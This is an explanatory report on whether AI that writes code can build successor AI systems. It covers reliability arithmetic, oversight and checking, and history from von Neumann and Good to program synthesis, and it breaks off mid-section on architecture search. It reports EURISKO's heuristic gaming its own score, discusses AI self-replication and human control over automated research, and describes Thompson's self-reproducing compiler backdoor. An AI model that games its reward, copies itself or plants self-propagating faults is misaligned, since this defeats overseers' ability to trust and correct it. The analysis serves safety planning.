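# Whether AI that writes code can build more AI, and what that means for economic and safety planning

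## What it takes to make an AI system, and what reliability means here

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems help make better AI systems, which then help make still better ones. The idea is old, but Conitzer (2026) argues in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that it has become plausible only recently, because current systems can program, do mathematics and research, and work coherently over long periods.

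Language models, which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text, now write much of the software at the companies that develop them. *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic, reports that Anthropic's own model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026. But building an AI system takes more than code. A successor is a new AI system, with newly trained weights, that its makers intend to be better than the one that helped make it. Whether AI could build working successors without people also depends on the other things needed to build them, and on how often AI completes a long run of work correctly from start to finish.

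*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, gives two reasons why the answer matters for planning. Heavier automation would reduce people's understanding of the research and their control over it. Faster progress would leave them less time to respond to the results, such as a shock to the labour market or a tool for attackers.

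### The parts and the stages

A present-day AI system depends on training code, data, computing hardware, weights and a scaffold. Weights are the numbers in a neural network that determine its behaviour. The training code sets them by running the network on the data, scoring the output and adjusting the weights slightly, over and over, on large numbers of specialised chips. The scaffold is the ordinary software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, does not count a bare model that answers once as an agent, but does count the same model inside a loop with tools and memory. A coding agent is a language model in a scaffold that lets it write, run, test and correct code over many steps.

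Programmers, human or artificial, write the training code and the scaffold line by line. The weights come from a training run, which can use flawless code and still yield a poor model because the data were bad or the idea behind it was wrong. AI tools can help produce some of the data. Toner and colleagues report that an employee of a leading AI company used them to generate around a thousand new environments for training future models, far more than he could have made himself. Chips are further from a coding agent's reach because software helps design them but factories have to make them.

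*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, lists more than sixty tasks involved in making a new model from these parts and sorts them into six stages. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the same stages to classify what OpenAI's researchers ask coding agents to do. The last column of the table below is a rough judgement that comes from neither source.

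| Stage | What it covers | How much is programming |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to allocate resources | Almost none |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Little |
| Build | Code and datasets | Most |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models to users | Some; much is watching and repairing |
| Analyze | Experiments, models, deployment, outside work | Some; scripts are code, interpretation is not |
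| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Almost none |

An AI that wrote all of a laboratory's code would therefore have taken over most of one stage and parts of a few others. Choosing a question, judging a surprising result and deciding what to train next would remain. Anthropic similarly reports that its models carry out well-specified experiments at least as well as skilled people but lag well behind them in choosing goals. Epoch AI cautions, however, that its list describes how people do AI research, and that AI systems might make progress without doing everything on it. For instance, they may not need to write memos to each other.

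### Copies, scaffolds and successors

"AI that produces more AI" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

An AI system might self-replicate, which means making a working copy of itself on another computer. This requires access to the weights, a machine that can run them, and some skill in system administration. It doesn't require research, and the copy is no better than the original.

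An agent might also change its scaffold by rewriting its own instructions, tools or memory without changing its weights. Chen and colleagues call this the most concrete form of an agent rewriting itself, because a scaffold is software that anyone, including the agent, can edit. Such changes take few resources to try and are quick to test.

Training a successor is a much larger undertaking that draws on all six stages and needs hardware on a different scale. Even then, the process is recursive only if the successor is better at making the next one. *ReSI* (2026), a paper on applying such loops to safety, credits the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy with distinguishing self-modification, self-improvement within a fixed algorithm, and recursive self-improvement, where each version is better at optimizing the versions after it. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), another survey,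 also doesn't count repeated optimization alone as evidence of recursive self-improvement. For example, a model could get better at chess with every generation without getting better at AI research.

### How much people do

Human involvement also comes in degrees. With assistance, a person drives the work and the AI speeds up parts of it. With delegation, a person sets the goal and approves the result, while the AI does most of the work in between. With autonomy, the AI does the whole job with little or no human involvement. On Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5, assistance corresponds roughly to 2 ("assists"), delegation to 3 and 4 ("collaborates" and "leads"), and autonomy to 5 ("autonomous").

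Anthropic gives the example of how its own staff gain responsibility. A junior employee is asked to fix a broken export button, a more experienced one has to find out why the network slows down under heavy load, and the most senior decide what the team should build next quarter. An AI system can do the first two jobs when people delegate them, but to make its successors autonomously, it would also have to do the third.

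It also matters which steps still involve people. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that any claim of autonomous self-improvement should specify how much humans are involved and at which steps. Chen and colleagues sort systems by who validates an improvement: a person who reviews each change, a person who audits outcomes and controls release, or nobody. A laboratory could let agents run every experiment and still have a committee decide what to train.

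AI companies use "recursive self-improvement" for different combinations of these things. Anthropic reserves the phrase for a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and says that it has not reached that point. OpenAI has used it more loosely. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes the company as seeing "early signs" of RSI in today's systems, while OpenAI elsewhere keeps "full RSI" for an end state that it does not yet know how to reach safely. Its nearer goals are forms of delegation. The "research intern" that it says it now has carries out well-defined tasks under human direction; the "researcher" that it wants by March 2028 would, in the account of Fortune (2026), set its own research questions and need less supervision. Elon Musk has said of xAI's Grok models that each is built by the one before it, and in the same breath that the process is not fully automated,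 according to the Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*

Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, calls the two ends of this range weak and strong recursion. Recursion is weak when a technology is used to make more and better versions of itself, as iron tools were in ironworking. It is strong when the technology can plan and develop its successor autonomously, which the essay says has never happened. The distinction is a good one, though most of the present dispute is about cases in between. Two people can agree on every fact about a laboratory and still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun there. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, also questions what the "self" refers to. The most deflationary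 answer, in *From AGI to ASI* (2026), is that the word means only that the process feeds back into itself.

### Time horizon, and why half the time is not reliability

The usual measure of how much work an AI system can take on is its time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is the time a skilled human needs. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, devised the measure and explains the procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks and times them, runs an AI agent on each task six times, and fits a curve that predicts success from task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures how difficult a task an agent can complete, not how long the agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at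 several times faster than people do.

The tasks are self-contained, automatically scored problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, so they cover the "build" stage far more than the "decide" stage. METR (2026) reported in March that there are only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and that the resulting error is often a factor of two in either direction.

A 50% horizon of ten hours does not mean that a manager can hand over ten-hour tasks. One of the measure's creators, in a January note for METR (2026), warns against exactly this reading, and adds that some tasks need a success rate of 98% or more before automating them is worthwhile, namely those where errors are costly and hard to spot. The shape of the curve shows how much that demand costs. If *h* is the 50% horizon and *t* the length of a task, the fitted chance of success is

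p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β · log₂(h/t)))

and METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) puts the average slope β at roughly 0.6. Each doubling of task length then multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. Solving for other success rates gives an 80% horizon of about a fifth of *h* and a 99% horizon of about a two-hundredth. For the agent with ten hours at 50%, that is two hours at 80% and three minutes at 99%.

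The three-minute figure is an extrapolation and could be badly wrong. METR's January note estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 highly diverse tasks in each length range, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty, and no such test exists. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* addresses the objection that the bar is unfair because people fail at long tasks too. It proposes measuring the task length up to which a model is more reliable than the human testers, and finds much faster progress on that measure. The principle is sound, but the human data are a weak basis for it because METR's testers often failed for reasons unrelated to the task.

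### Chains of steps

Building a successor to an AI system takes a long sequence of tasks. OpenAI describes its research as a process in which capabilities advance when all the steps go right together, from designing an improvement to catching bugs in training, and a failure at any step can hold up the whole process. Suppose a project has 100 steps, all of which must be right, and errors occur independently. An error here means one that carries over into the next step, so a failed experiment that somebody notices doesn't count. If each step has a 90% chance of success, the project succeeds with probability 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%. At 99% per step, the probability is about 37%. A 50% chance of success requires about 99.3% per step.

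Checking makes the chain much more likely to succeed. Suppose a checker catches 90% of the 90% worker's failures and sends them back for another try. Of every 100 attempts, 90 are right and pass, nine are wrong and get caught, and one is wrong but gets through. Each accepted step is then right with probability 0.9/(0.9 + 0.01), or about 98.9%, and the chain succeeds about 33% of the time, with only about 10% more attempts.

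| Worker and checker | Accepted step is right | 100 steps all right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% worker, no checker | 90% | 0.003% |
| 99% worker, no checker | 99% | 37% |
| 90% worker, checker catches 90% of failures | 98.9% | 33% |
| 90% worker, checker catches 50% of failures | 94.7% | 0.4% |
| 90% worker, two independent checkers that each catch 90% | 99.9% | 89% |

Some of the assumptions behind these numbers are harmless. The calculation leaves out false alarms, but a checker that wrongly rejected one good step in ten would only lower the 33% to about 29%. Treating errors at different steps as independent is, if anything, pessimistic, because if errors cluster in a few projects, more of the others finish without any.

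The assumption about retries is more doubtful, because it treats each attempt as independent of the others. METR found that a GPT-5 agent, on tasks near its 50% horizon, succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and varied only on the rest. If a worker always fails on one step in ten and never on the others, retrying a failed step until the checker accepts something means that it eventually accepts a wrong answer, and the chain's chance of success is back at 0.003%. The sensible alternative is to stop and call a person, which is delegation. In OpenAI's records for the past six months, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

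The problem is worse when the same model writes and checks the code. A model that misread a specification while writing will probably misread it again while reviewing, so it will miss the very errors it makes. If that cuts the catch rate from 90% to 50%, the chain's chance of success falls from 33% to under half a percent. Chen and colleagues report that without outside feedback, language models largely cannot correct their own reasoning and sometimes make it worse. Nearly all the newer systems in their survey rely on an external signal, such as running the code. Anthropic found in a retrospective test that automatic review by Claude would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. This is not a general catch rate, because the bugs had already escaped the checks used at the time, and it does not measure how well Claude catches its own mistakes, because engineers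 had written the code. But it suggests that 90% is a generous assumption for the errors that reach users.

Running a test suite or timing a training run gives a check that is unaffected by the code writer's misunderstandings. Where such checks exist, the figures in the last row of the table become achievable. They exist mainly for building and running AI systems. When deciding what is worth building, the closest thing to a test is often the finished model.

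## Before 2015: theories of self-improving and self-reproducing programs

People have hoped that computers would take over programming almost since programming began. The IBM team that started work on the Fortran language in 1954 thought the benefits would be large if the company's next big computer, the 704, could "code problems for itself" as well as human coders did and without their errors. Backus, Beeber and colleagues (1957) explained in *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* that preparing a problem made up about two-thirds of the cost of solving it, and that planning, writing and debugging the program took more than 90% of the time.

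The Fortran team built something narrower, a compiler, which is a program that turns a procedure written in algebra-like notation into instructions for the machine. In the paper's example, a programmer took a one-day course and wrote 47 statements in four hours, and the 704 turned them into about 1,000 instructions in six minutes. An error in one statement made the output wrong. He fixed it, and guessed that coding the job by hand might have taken three days. Earlier "automatic programming" systems had slowed the machine down five- or tenfold, as Backus later recalled, so compiled code that could compete with hand-written programs was a real advance. But a person still had to work out the procedure. Gottschlich, Carbin and colleagues (2018), in *The Three Pillars of Machine Programming*, trace the automation of programming back to Fortran, and observe that describing anything complex in enough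 detail for a machine soon becomes a form of programming.

A compiler can also translate itself. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) uses the example of the C compiler, which is itself written in C. The current version translates the next version's source code into a binary, the form that the machine runs. Each version therefore produces its successor, but a programmer writes every new feature.

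Suppose a programmer adds an optimization to a compiler's source code that makes compiled programs run 20% faster. The old compiler compiles this source into a new compiler, which produces faster programs but still runs at the old speed. If the new compiler then compiles its own source, the resulting compiler runs faster too. A third round changes nothing, because a faster compiler is no better at finding new optimizations.

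### A machine that builds itself

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether a machine could produce another machine as complicated as itself. Experience suggested that it couldn't, since factories are more complicated than what they make. There was also a logical worry that a machine would need to contain a complete description of itself to build a copy, and that this description would have to include a description of the description, and so on without end.

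Von Neumann, in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, avoided the regress with a machine made of three parts, floating in a reservoir of about a dozen kinds of component:

- A is a builder. Given a description I of any machine, it assembles that machine.
- B is a copier. Given I, it produces a second I, without interpreting it.
- C is a controller. It has A build the machine, has B copy the description, puts the copy into the new machine and releases it.

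A, B and C together form a machine called D. If D holds a description of some machine X, it builds X and gives it a copy of that description. When X is D itself, the description is I_D, so D carrying I_D builds another D carrying I_D. I_D doesn't have to describe itself, because it covers only A, B and C, and D exists before anyone writes I_D.

The machine uses the same description in two ways. A executes it to build the offspring's body, and B copies it without interpreting it, so that the offspring has a description of its own. Both are necessary, because an offspring without a description couldn't reproduce, and without execution there would be no offspring.

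The construction also allows for inheritance. Von Neumann extended the description to cover D plus some other machine F, so that each generation makes both a copy of itself and an F. If a random change alters the part that describes F, the machine still reproduces but makes a different by-product. Changes elsewhere usually end reproduction. He concluded that machines below some minimum level of complication can only make simpler machines, while those above it can make equally complicated machines or even "higher entities".

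This result shows only that such construction is possible. Von Neumann noted that when a machine builds something more complicated than itself, the extra complexity must come from the instructions. His machine doesn't write those instructions. An engineer could supply better ones, or mutation and selection could slowly produce them. In AI terms, he explained self-replication but left open how a machine could design a better successor.

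### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good proposed that the machine would do the designing. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, expected the first such machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and all later ones to be the work of ultraintelligent machines. His argument takes only a few lines:

1. People can build an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity.
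2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. The better machines could design still better ones, and so on, giving an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. He was wrong, but his argument doesn't depend on the date. He called that machine the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Some quotations omit this condition, but Vernor Vinge's essay *Technological Singularity* includes it.

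The second premise is hard to dispute, and the third follows from the first two. If people could design the machine, and it is better at design than they are, it should be able to improve on their best work, which includes itself. The fourth step needs evidence. The explosion follows only if a better designer improves designs faster than designs get harder to improve, though Good wrote that it would "unquestionably" follow. The philosopher David Chalmers called a version of this condition the "proportionality thesis". *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) quotes him as saying that a given increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems that can then be designed.

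A little arithmetic shows how much depends on it. Suppose that the first successor is better than its maker by 10 points on some scale, and that each later gain is k times the one before. The total gain after n generations is

10 × (1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ⁻¹)

If k is 0.5, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and the total never reaches 20. If k is 1, every generation adds another 10. If k is 1.1, the tenth generation adds about 24, bringing the total above 150. All three cases are recursive self-improvement, but only the last accelerates. The points are hypothetical, since nobody has a scale that measures intelligence in equal units. Later growth models replace them with quantities such as research effort and software efficiency.

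### Two attempts at self-improvement

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, tried to build a self-improving program in the late 1970s and early 1980s. His earlier program AM had explored elementary mathematics using heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as "if a concept has very few examples, try generalising it". It arrived at ideas like prime numbers but then stopped making progress. Lenat blamed the heuristics, which stayed the same as AM developed new concepts. In his next program, EURISKO, he stored heuristics in the same form as concepts, so that heuristics could change each other and create new ones. The interpreter that ran the heuristics stayed as he had written it.

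EURISKO's best-known success was in a war game called Traveller, in which players design a fleet of spaceships under a long rulebook and a fixed budget. Fleets that Lenat designed with EURISKO won the national tournament in 1981 and 1982. The program's role was assistance, or perhaps delegation, and well short of autonomy, because Lenat went through its results each morning and steered it away from dead ends. He put the credit for the win at about 60% his and 40% EURISKO's.

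Some of EURISKO's self-modification went wrong. The program scored heuristics partly by the value of the discoveries they had contributed to. One heuristic rose to the top by adding its own name to the records of other heuristics' discoveries, which raised its score without improving anything else.

In 1984 Lenat and John Seely Brown gave an explanation for the slowdown. AM had done well because Lisp, the language it was written in, suits mathematics. A small change to a short Lisp program often produces another meaningful mathematical concept. Heuristics took much longer code, and small changes to it mostly produced nonsense. Lenat had to devise a better language for expressing heuristics, a kind of redesign the program couldn't do itself. He then turned to Cyc, a project in which people entered common-sense knowledge by hand. EURISKO is only weak evidence about self-improvement in general,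 because one person ran it and nearly all the available information comes from his own accounts. Still, it fits the case of k below 1 well, because the program found improvements but each round made the next one harder to find.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, deals with bad modifications by demanding proof. The machine runs an ordinary problem-solving program alongside a proof searcher. It starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, what it knows of its environment and the utility it should maximise. The searcher works through possible proofs, looking for one that shows

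expected utility of switching to the new program now > expected utility of keeping the old one and searching on

The machine rewrites itself only when it finds such a proof, and the rewrite may replace any part, including the proof searcher. Because the right-hand side covers all the alternatives that the machine might find later, a rewrite that passes is the best choice available, given the axioms. A heuristic that inflated its own score would pass only if the axioms defined utility badly.

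A Gödel machine rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is an improvement, so it would accept almost no changes. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length, and any interesting claim about a large program in an uncertain world would need a very long proof. Nobody can write down adequate axioms for that world. Gödel's incompleteness theorem, after which the machine is named, also implies that some real improvements cannot be proved. In practice, machine learning researchers adopt a new training method when experiments favour it, usually without being able to prove why it works. A Gödel machine set to do their job would probably run its initial program indefinitely. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a much later system, also rewrites itself, but it tests changes instead of requiring proof that they help.

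### Hanson and Yudkowsky

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, argued about Good's intelligence explosion on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought a single AI project could improve its system so quickly that it overtook everyone else, which Hanson thought very unlikely.

Hanson's best argument came from the history of growth. Even when growth sped up greatly, as with farming and industry, the gains came from many innovations, most of them small, that spread through trade and imitation. Firms have long used their own tools to make better ones, and none has outgrown the world economy. He expected AI to depend in the same way on a large stock of knowledge built up by many people, which would make it hard for one team to pull far ahead. His argument is compatible with fast growth overall, and Yudkowsky cites earlier work in which Hanson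 predicts a world economy that doubles every month to every year.

Yudkowsky replied that this history lacks the feedback loop in dispute, because people never used the gains from agriculture, science and computing to build larger or faster brains or better algorithms for running them. An AI could do all of these, so growth rates from a world of fixed brains may be of little use in predicting its growth.

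His 2013 paper tries to turn the dispute into a question about returns on "cognitive reinvestment", and borrows k from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of neutrons that one neutron leads to. He describes three cases:

| Return | Argument | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| k below 1 | Search spaces are exponentially large, so ever more work buys ever smaller gains | AI improvement fizzles out |
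| k slightly above 1 | The world economy already reinvests its discoveries and grows roughly exponentially | Growth speeds up gradually, across the whole economy |
| k well above 1, on short cycles | An AI can rewrite its software or obtain more hardware at once | One system may pull away from the rest |

Yudkowsky attributes the middle view roughly to Hanson, but notes that Hanson hadn't confirmed it. For the first view, he gives a formula in which work w returns only log(w). If w is 1,000, the first round returns about 6.91 units. Adding those units to the work raises the next return by less than 0.01.

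The length of the cycle matters as much as k. In the first artificial chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006, and the reaction doubled only every two minutes because a small share of the neutrons were released after a delay. Yudkowsky writes that it would have doubled every tenth of a second if k had been 1.0006 without counting the delayed neutrons. He says he isn't arguing by analogy, but the distinction between k and cycle length also applies to AI. An AI can complete a cycle of improvement much sooner if it only has to edit software than if it needs a new chip factory.

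The evidence on k was thin. Chess programs need exponentially more computing power for steady gains in rating, which suggests that self-improvement would fizzle out, although their algorithms had recently improved much faster than their hardware. Yudkowsky's main evidence for high returns was human evolution, which didn't need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified", and it is also a weak guide because natural selection and engineering produce improvements in different ways. The paper ends by posing an open problem.

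The two positions also conflict less than they appeared to in the debate. Hanson's history bears mainly on whether one project would leave the others behind, while Yudkowsky's reply mainly addresses whether overall progress would accelerate. AI could greatly speed up AI research while several companies stayed roughly level with one another.

### Faults that pass down the line

None of these theories requires a successor to be sound in every respect. Von Neumann recognized part of this problem in the discussion of his lecture, where he said that one can always build a second machine to watch the first and correct its errors, but then nothing checks the second.

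Thompson turned this into a working attack on the C compiler, starting from a harmless example. To teach the compiler a new symbol for the vertical tab character, a programmer writes the character's number, 11, into the compiler's source and compiles it once. The programmer can then define the symbol in terms of itself and delete the number from the source. Every later compiler gets the number from the binary of the one before.

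He then used the same method to plant a fault. He changed the compiler so that, whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a password he knew. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have spotted this, so he added a second change that recognised the compiler's own source and inserted both changes into the new binary. After compiling this version once, he could delete both changes from the source, and each faulty compiler would still produce another from the clean source. The second change relied on a self-reproducing program that works much like von Neumann's machine, printing one string of text both as data and as code.

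Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code makes untrusted code safe. That is true of reading the source, but compiled binaries can also be compared. A note in an annotated edition of the lecture points to a way of doing this in David A. Wheeler's doctoral dissertation. A tester compiles the suspect compiler's source with an unrelated compiler, uses the result to compile the same source again, and compares the final binary with the one the suspect produces from its own source. If the two should match bit for bit but don't, something is wrong. The method works because the unrelated compiler is unlikely to contain the same hidden fault.

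Thompson had ended his lecture by warning of an "explosive situation" developing as young people broke into computers. Four years later, on 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself across the Internet. The Morris worm could not improve itself. It got into machines running versions of Unix by exploiting flaws in their mail and user-lookup programs and by guessing passwords. It checked whether a machine already held a copy, but one time in seven it stayed regardless, so copies accumulated until machines slowed severely.

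The best-known contemporary estimate is that the Morris worm infected 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the 60,000 or so then on the Internet. People at MIT got this figure by applying a rough infection rate of 10% to a rough total, so it was closer to a guess than a count. The worm spread mostly within hours. Programmers at Berkeley, MIT and elsewhere analyzed it and sent out fixes over the next day or two, sometimes by telephone because many sites had disconnected from the network.

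In early December, about a month after the worm struck, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, announced a Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University to give sites one place to report attacks and get advice. That was very quick for a new institution, and it helped that the worm had done little lasting damage and that the people who understood it already knew one another. The team could coordinate and advise, but it could not make anyone install a fix.

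## 2015–2019: what machines could program, and what people expected of them

By 2015 neural networks had become good at recognising images and speech, and researchers began to try them on programming. Some projects had machines write short programs. Others had machines choose the layout of neural networks, which newspapers reported as AI building AI. The two kinds of work hardly overlapped. The program-writing systems could produce five lines of code but not the code to train a neural network, and the layout systems couldn't write code at all.

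### DeepCoder

Program synthesis is the automatic construction of a program from a specification, such as examples of inputs and outputs. The traditional method is search, in which a computer tries one program after another until it finds one that gives the right output for every example. The number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length, so this is practical only for short programs. *DeepCoder* (Balog, Gaunt and colleagues, 2016) used a neural network to decide which programs to try first.

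The researchers first designed a small language whose programs handle only whole numbers and lists of them. Each line applies one function to an input or to the result of an earlier line, and the result of the last line is the output. Some functions, such as SORT, REVERSE and SUM, need only the data they act on. Others also need an operation or a test. MAP applies an operation such as "times 4" to every number in a list, and FILTER keeps the numbers that pass a test such as "less than 0". The language has 34 functions, operations and tests in total. A programmer can't write a loop or an "if" statement in it, although functions like SORT loop internally.

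One of the paper's examples has this input and output:

- Input: −17, −3, 4, 11, 0, −5, −9, 13, 6, 6, −8, 11
- Output: −12, −20, −32, −36, −68

The output contains several clues. All its numbers are negative and divisible by 4, they run in descending order, and each is four times a number in the input. That suggests a program that filters, multiplies and sorts, and a four-line program does fit:

| Line | Result |
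|---|---|
| FILTER: keep numbers below 0 | −17, −3, −5, −9, −8 |
| MAP: multiply each by 4 | −68, −12, −20, −36, −32 |
| SORT: put in ascending order | −68, −36, −32, −20, −12 |
| REVERSE | −12, −20, −32, −36, −68 |

DeepCoder's network learns to use clues like these. Given five input-output pairs from the same unknown program, it estimates the probability that the program contains each of the 34 building blocks. It doesn't write code or predict the order of the lines. To train it, the team had a computer list possible programs in the language, throw out those with pointless steps or a shorter equivalent, and run the rest on suitable inputs. This gave them as many programs with known building blocks as they needed.

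In the version that gained most from the predictions, the search starts with only the most probable blocks and tries every program it can make from them. If none fits, it adds the next most probable block and starts again. A bad prediction therefore slows the search but doesn't rule out the right program. Balog and colleagues assume that search time is roughly proportional to Cᵀ, where C is the number of blocks in use and T is the number of lines. On that assumption, searching for a five-line program with 10 blocks instead of 34 takes (10/34)⁵, or about 0.2%, of the time.

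On 500 three-line test programs, this kind of search needed a time limit of 861 milliseconds to solve 60% of the problems without the network and 27 milliseconds with it, a 32-fold speed-up. A simpler search without the network needed only 314 milliseconds, so the gain over the best alternative was about 12-fold. The main experiment used five-line programs and a network trained on four-line ones. Balog and colleagues reported speed-ups of between ten and a thousand times for many programs, depending on the search method.

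A thousandfold speed-up lets a search cover programs only one or two lines longer, because the number of possible programs grows exponentially with length. With roughly a hundred options per line, there are around 10¹⁰ five-line programs. The team's fastest search tried about three million programs a second, so it would take about an hour to try them all. Trying all the ten-line programs would take about a million years, or a thousand years with the speed-up.

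The team also showed that the language could express solutions to some of the easiest problems on programming competition websites. In one, a gardener wants a row of trees whose heights never increase from left to right, and the task is to compute how much she has to trim. If the heights are 8, 5, 7, 2 and 5, the lowest height so far at each tree is 8, 5, 5, 2 and 2. The differences are 0, 0, 2, 0 and 3, so she trims 5 in total. DeepCoder received only numbers, so a person first had to understand the problem and turn it into five examples with correct answers. Even with that help, most competition problems were out of reach, because they call for algorithms that the language can't express.

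The researchers behind DeepCoder trained it on programs they had generated, but press coverage gave the impression that it pieced its programs together from other people's code. For instance, the phrase "search a database of code snippets" appears in the caption describing DeepCoder in Communications of the ACM's *Software Synthesis Learns By Example*. In the article itself, Marc Brockschmidt, one of the researchers, explains that the team lacked a large enough collection of suitable programs, so they generated possible ones and pruned those that made no sense. Copying existing code wouldn't have helped on the tests, since the team made sure that every test program behaved differently from all the training programs.

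### Spreadsheets, Java fragments and bug fixes

FlashFill, a feature of Microsoft Excel, was the program synthesizer ordinary people were most likely to have used. A user types an example or two of the result, and FlashFill works out a rule and applies it to the rest of the column. Gottschlich and colleagues note that it often needs only one example, because its designers restricted it to a carefully built language for manipulating text and tuned how it ranks possible programs.

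Those preferences matter because one example can fit several rules. Suppose a user has a column of full names and types "Lovelace" next to "Ada Lovelace". The rule could be "take the last word", "take the second word" or "take everything after the first space". All three fit the example, but on "Ada King Lovelace" they give "Lovelace", "King" and "King Lovelace". More searching can't show which rule the user meant, so FlashFill has to guess, and the user has to check the results in the column.

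*Neural Sketch Learning for Conditional Program Generation* (Murali, Qi and colleagues, 2017) describes Bayou, a system from Rice University that produces code in a language much like Java, with thousands of data types and ready-made functions. A programmer gives a few hints, such as the names of functions or data types that the code should use. A neural network then proposes a sketch, which has the loops, branches and function calls of a program but no variable names. Finally, an ordinary search fills in the details, following the language's type rules.

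Given only the hint "readLine", Bayou could produce code that opened a file, read it line by line, closed it and handled errors such as a missing file. But the body of the loop was empty, so the programmer still had to write what should happen to each line. Bayou sometimes wrote code for reading from a different kind of source instead, which the programmer could rule out by adding a second hint.

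Unlike DeepCoder, Bayou learned from other people's code. It trained on about 150,000 methods, or short named blocks of code, from some 1,500 Android apps. Murali and colleagues then tested it on 10,000 methods they had set aside. With all the hints, Bayou's top ten suggestions included a program with the same structure as the original 59% of the time. With a quarter of the hints, typically two, the rate was 21%.

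These figures somewhat overstate Bayou's ability. The researchers extracted the hints from the programs that Bayou was supposed to find, whereas a programmer would have to guess them. Nearly half of the test cases also matched a combination of hints and sketch in the training data. With half the hints, Bayou succeeded on 44% of all test cases but only 23% of the new ones, which implies about 66% on those it had effectively seen before.

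Both teams also tried having a neural network write the program directly, with poor results. Balog and colleagues' version was competitive with the other methods only on programs of one or two lines. Dropping the sketches from Bayou cut its success rate from 59% to 13%, and about 3% of the output wasn't grammatical. It was reasonable to conclude that neural networks should guide a search and leave the exact code to other methods. That conclusion didn't hold for later language models, which write code directly and are much larger networks trained on much more data.

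SapFix, which Facebook announced in 2018, repaired existing code. When an automated testing tool called Sapienz made one of Facebook's apps crash, SapFix proposed a small change, such as undoing a recent edit or applying a standard repair like a check for a missing value. It then ran the tests again and sent a promising patch to an engineer, who decided whether to accept it.

| System | What a person supplied | What it produced | How anyone knew it was right |
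|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCoder | Five inputs with correct outputs | Up to five lines in a tiny language | It ran the program on the examples |
| FlashFill | A column of data and an example or two | A rule for transforming text | The user looked at the results |
| Bayou | Names of some functions or types to use | The outline of a short Java-like method | The search enforced type rules; a programmer judged the rest |
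| SapFix | A working app, its tests and repair templates | A small patch | The tests ran again, then an engineer reviewed it |

All four systems helped people with small jobs, and a person could usually check the result quickly, so a low success rate was tolerable. A programmer who gets ten suggestions from Bayou in about eight seconds loses little if nine are useless, but nobody could run a hundred such steps in a row without supervision.

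### Neural architecture search

The architecture of a neural network is its layout: how many layers it has, what each layer computes and how they connect. In the mid-2010s experts worked this out by hand, with a lot of trial and error. Neural architecture search is automatic search for the layout, scored by how well each candidate performs. Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, used one neural network, the controller, to design others. The search for an image classifier went as follows:

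1. The controller describes a candidate as a series of choices. For each layer it picks the size and number of filters, which are small pattern detectors, and the earlier layers that feed into it. Each pick is a random draw from the controller's current probabilities.
2. Ordinary software builds the candidate and trains it from scratch on 45,000 labelled pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs.
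3. The software tests the candidate on 5,000 other pictures. Its accuracy, cubed, is the reward R.
4. An update rule adjusts the controller's weights so that choices that led to above-average rewards become more probable, and the process repeats.

In simplified form, the update is

change in weights ∝ (R − b) × ∇ log P

where P is the probability that the controller gave to the choices it made, ∇ log P is the direction of adjustment that would raise that probability, and b is a running average of earlier rewards. Suppose b is 0.80. A candidate that is 95% accurate earns 0.95³, or about 0.86, so its choices become more probable. One that is 90% accurate earns about 0.73, so its choices become less probable. Cubing the accuracy makes differences near the top count for more: 5 points of accuracy become almost 13 points of reward.

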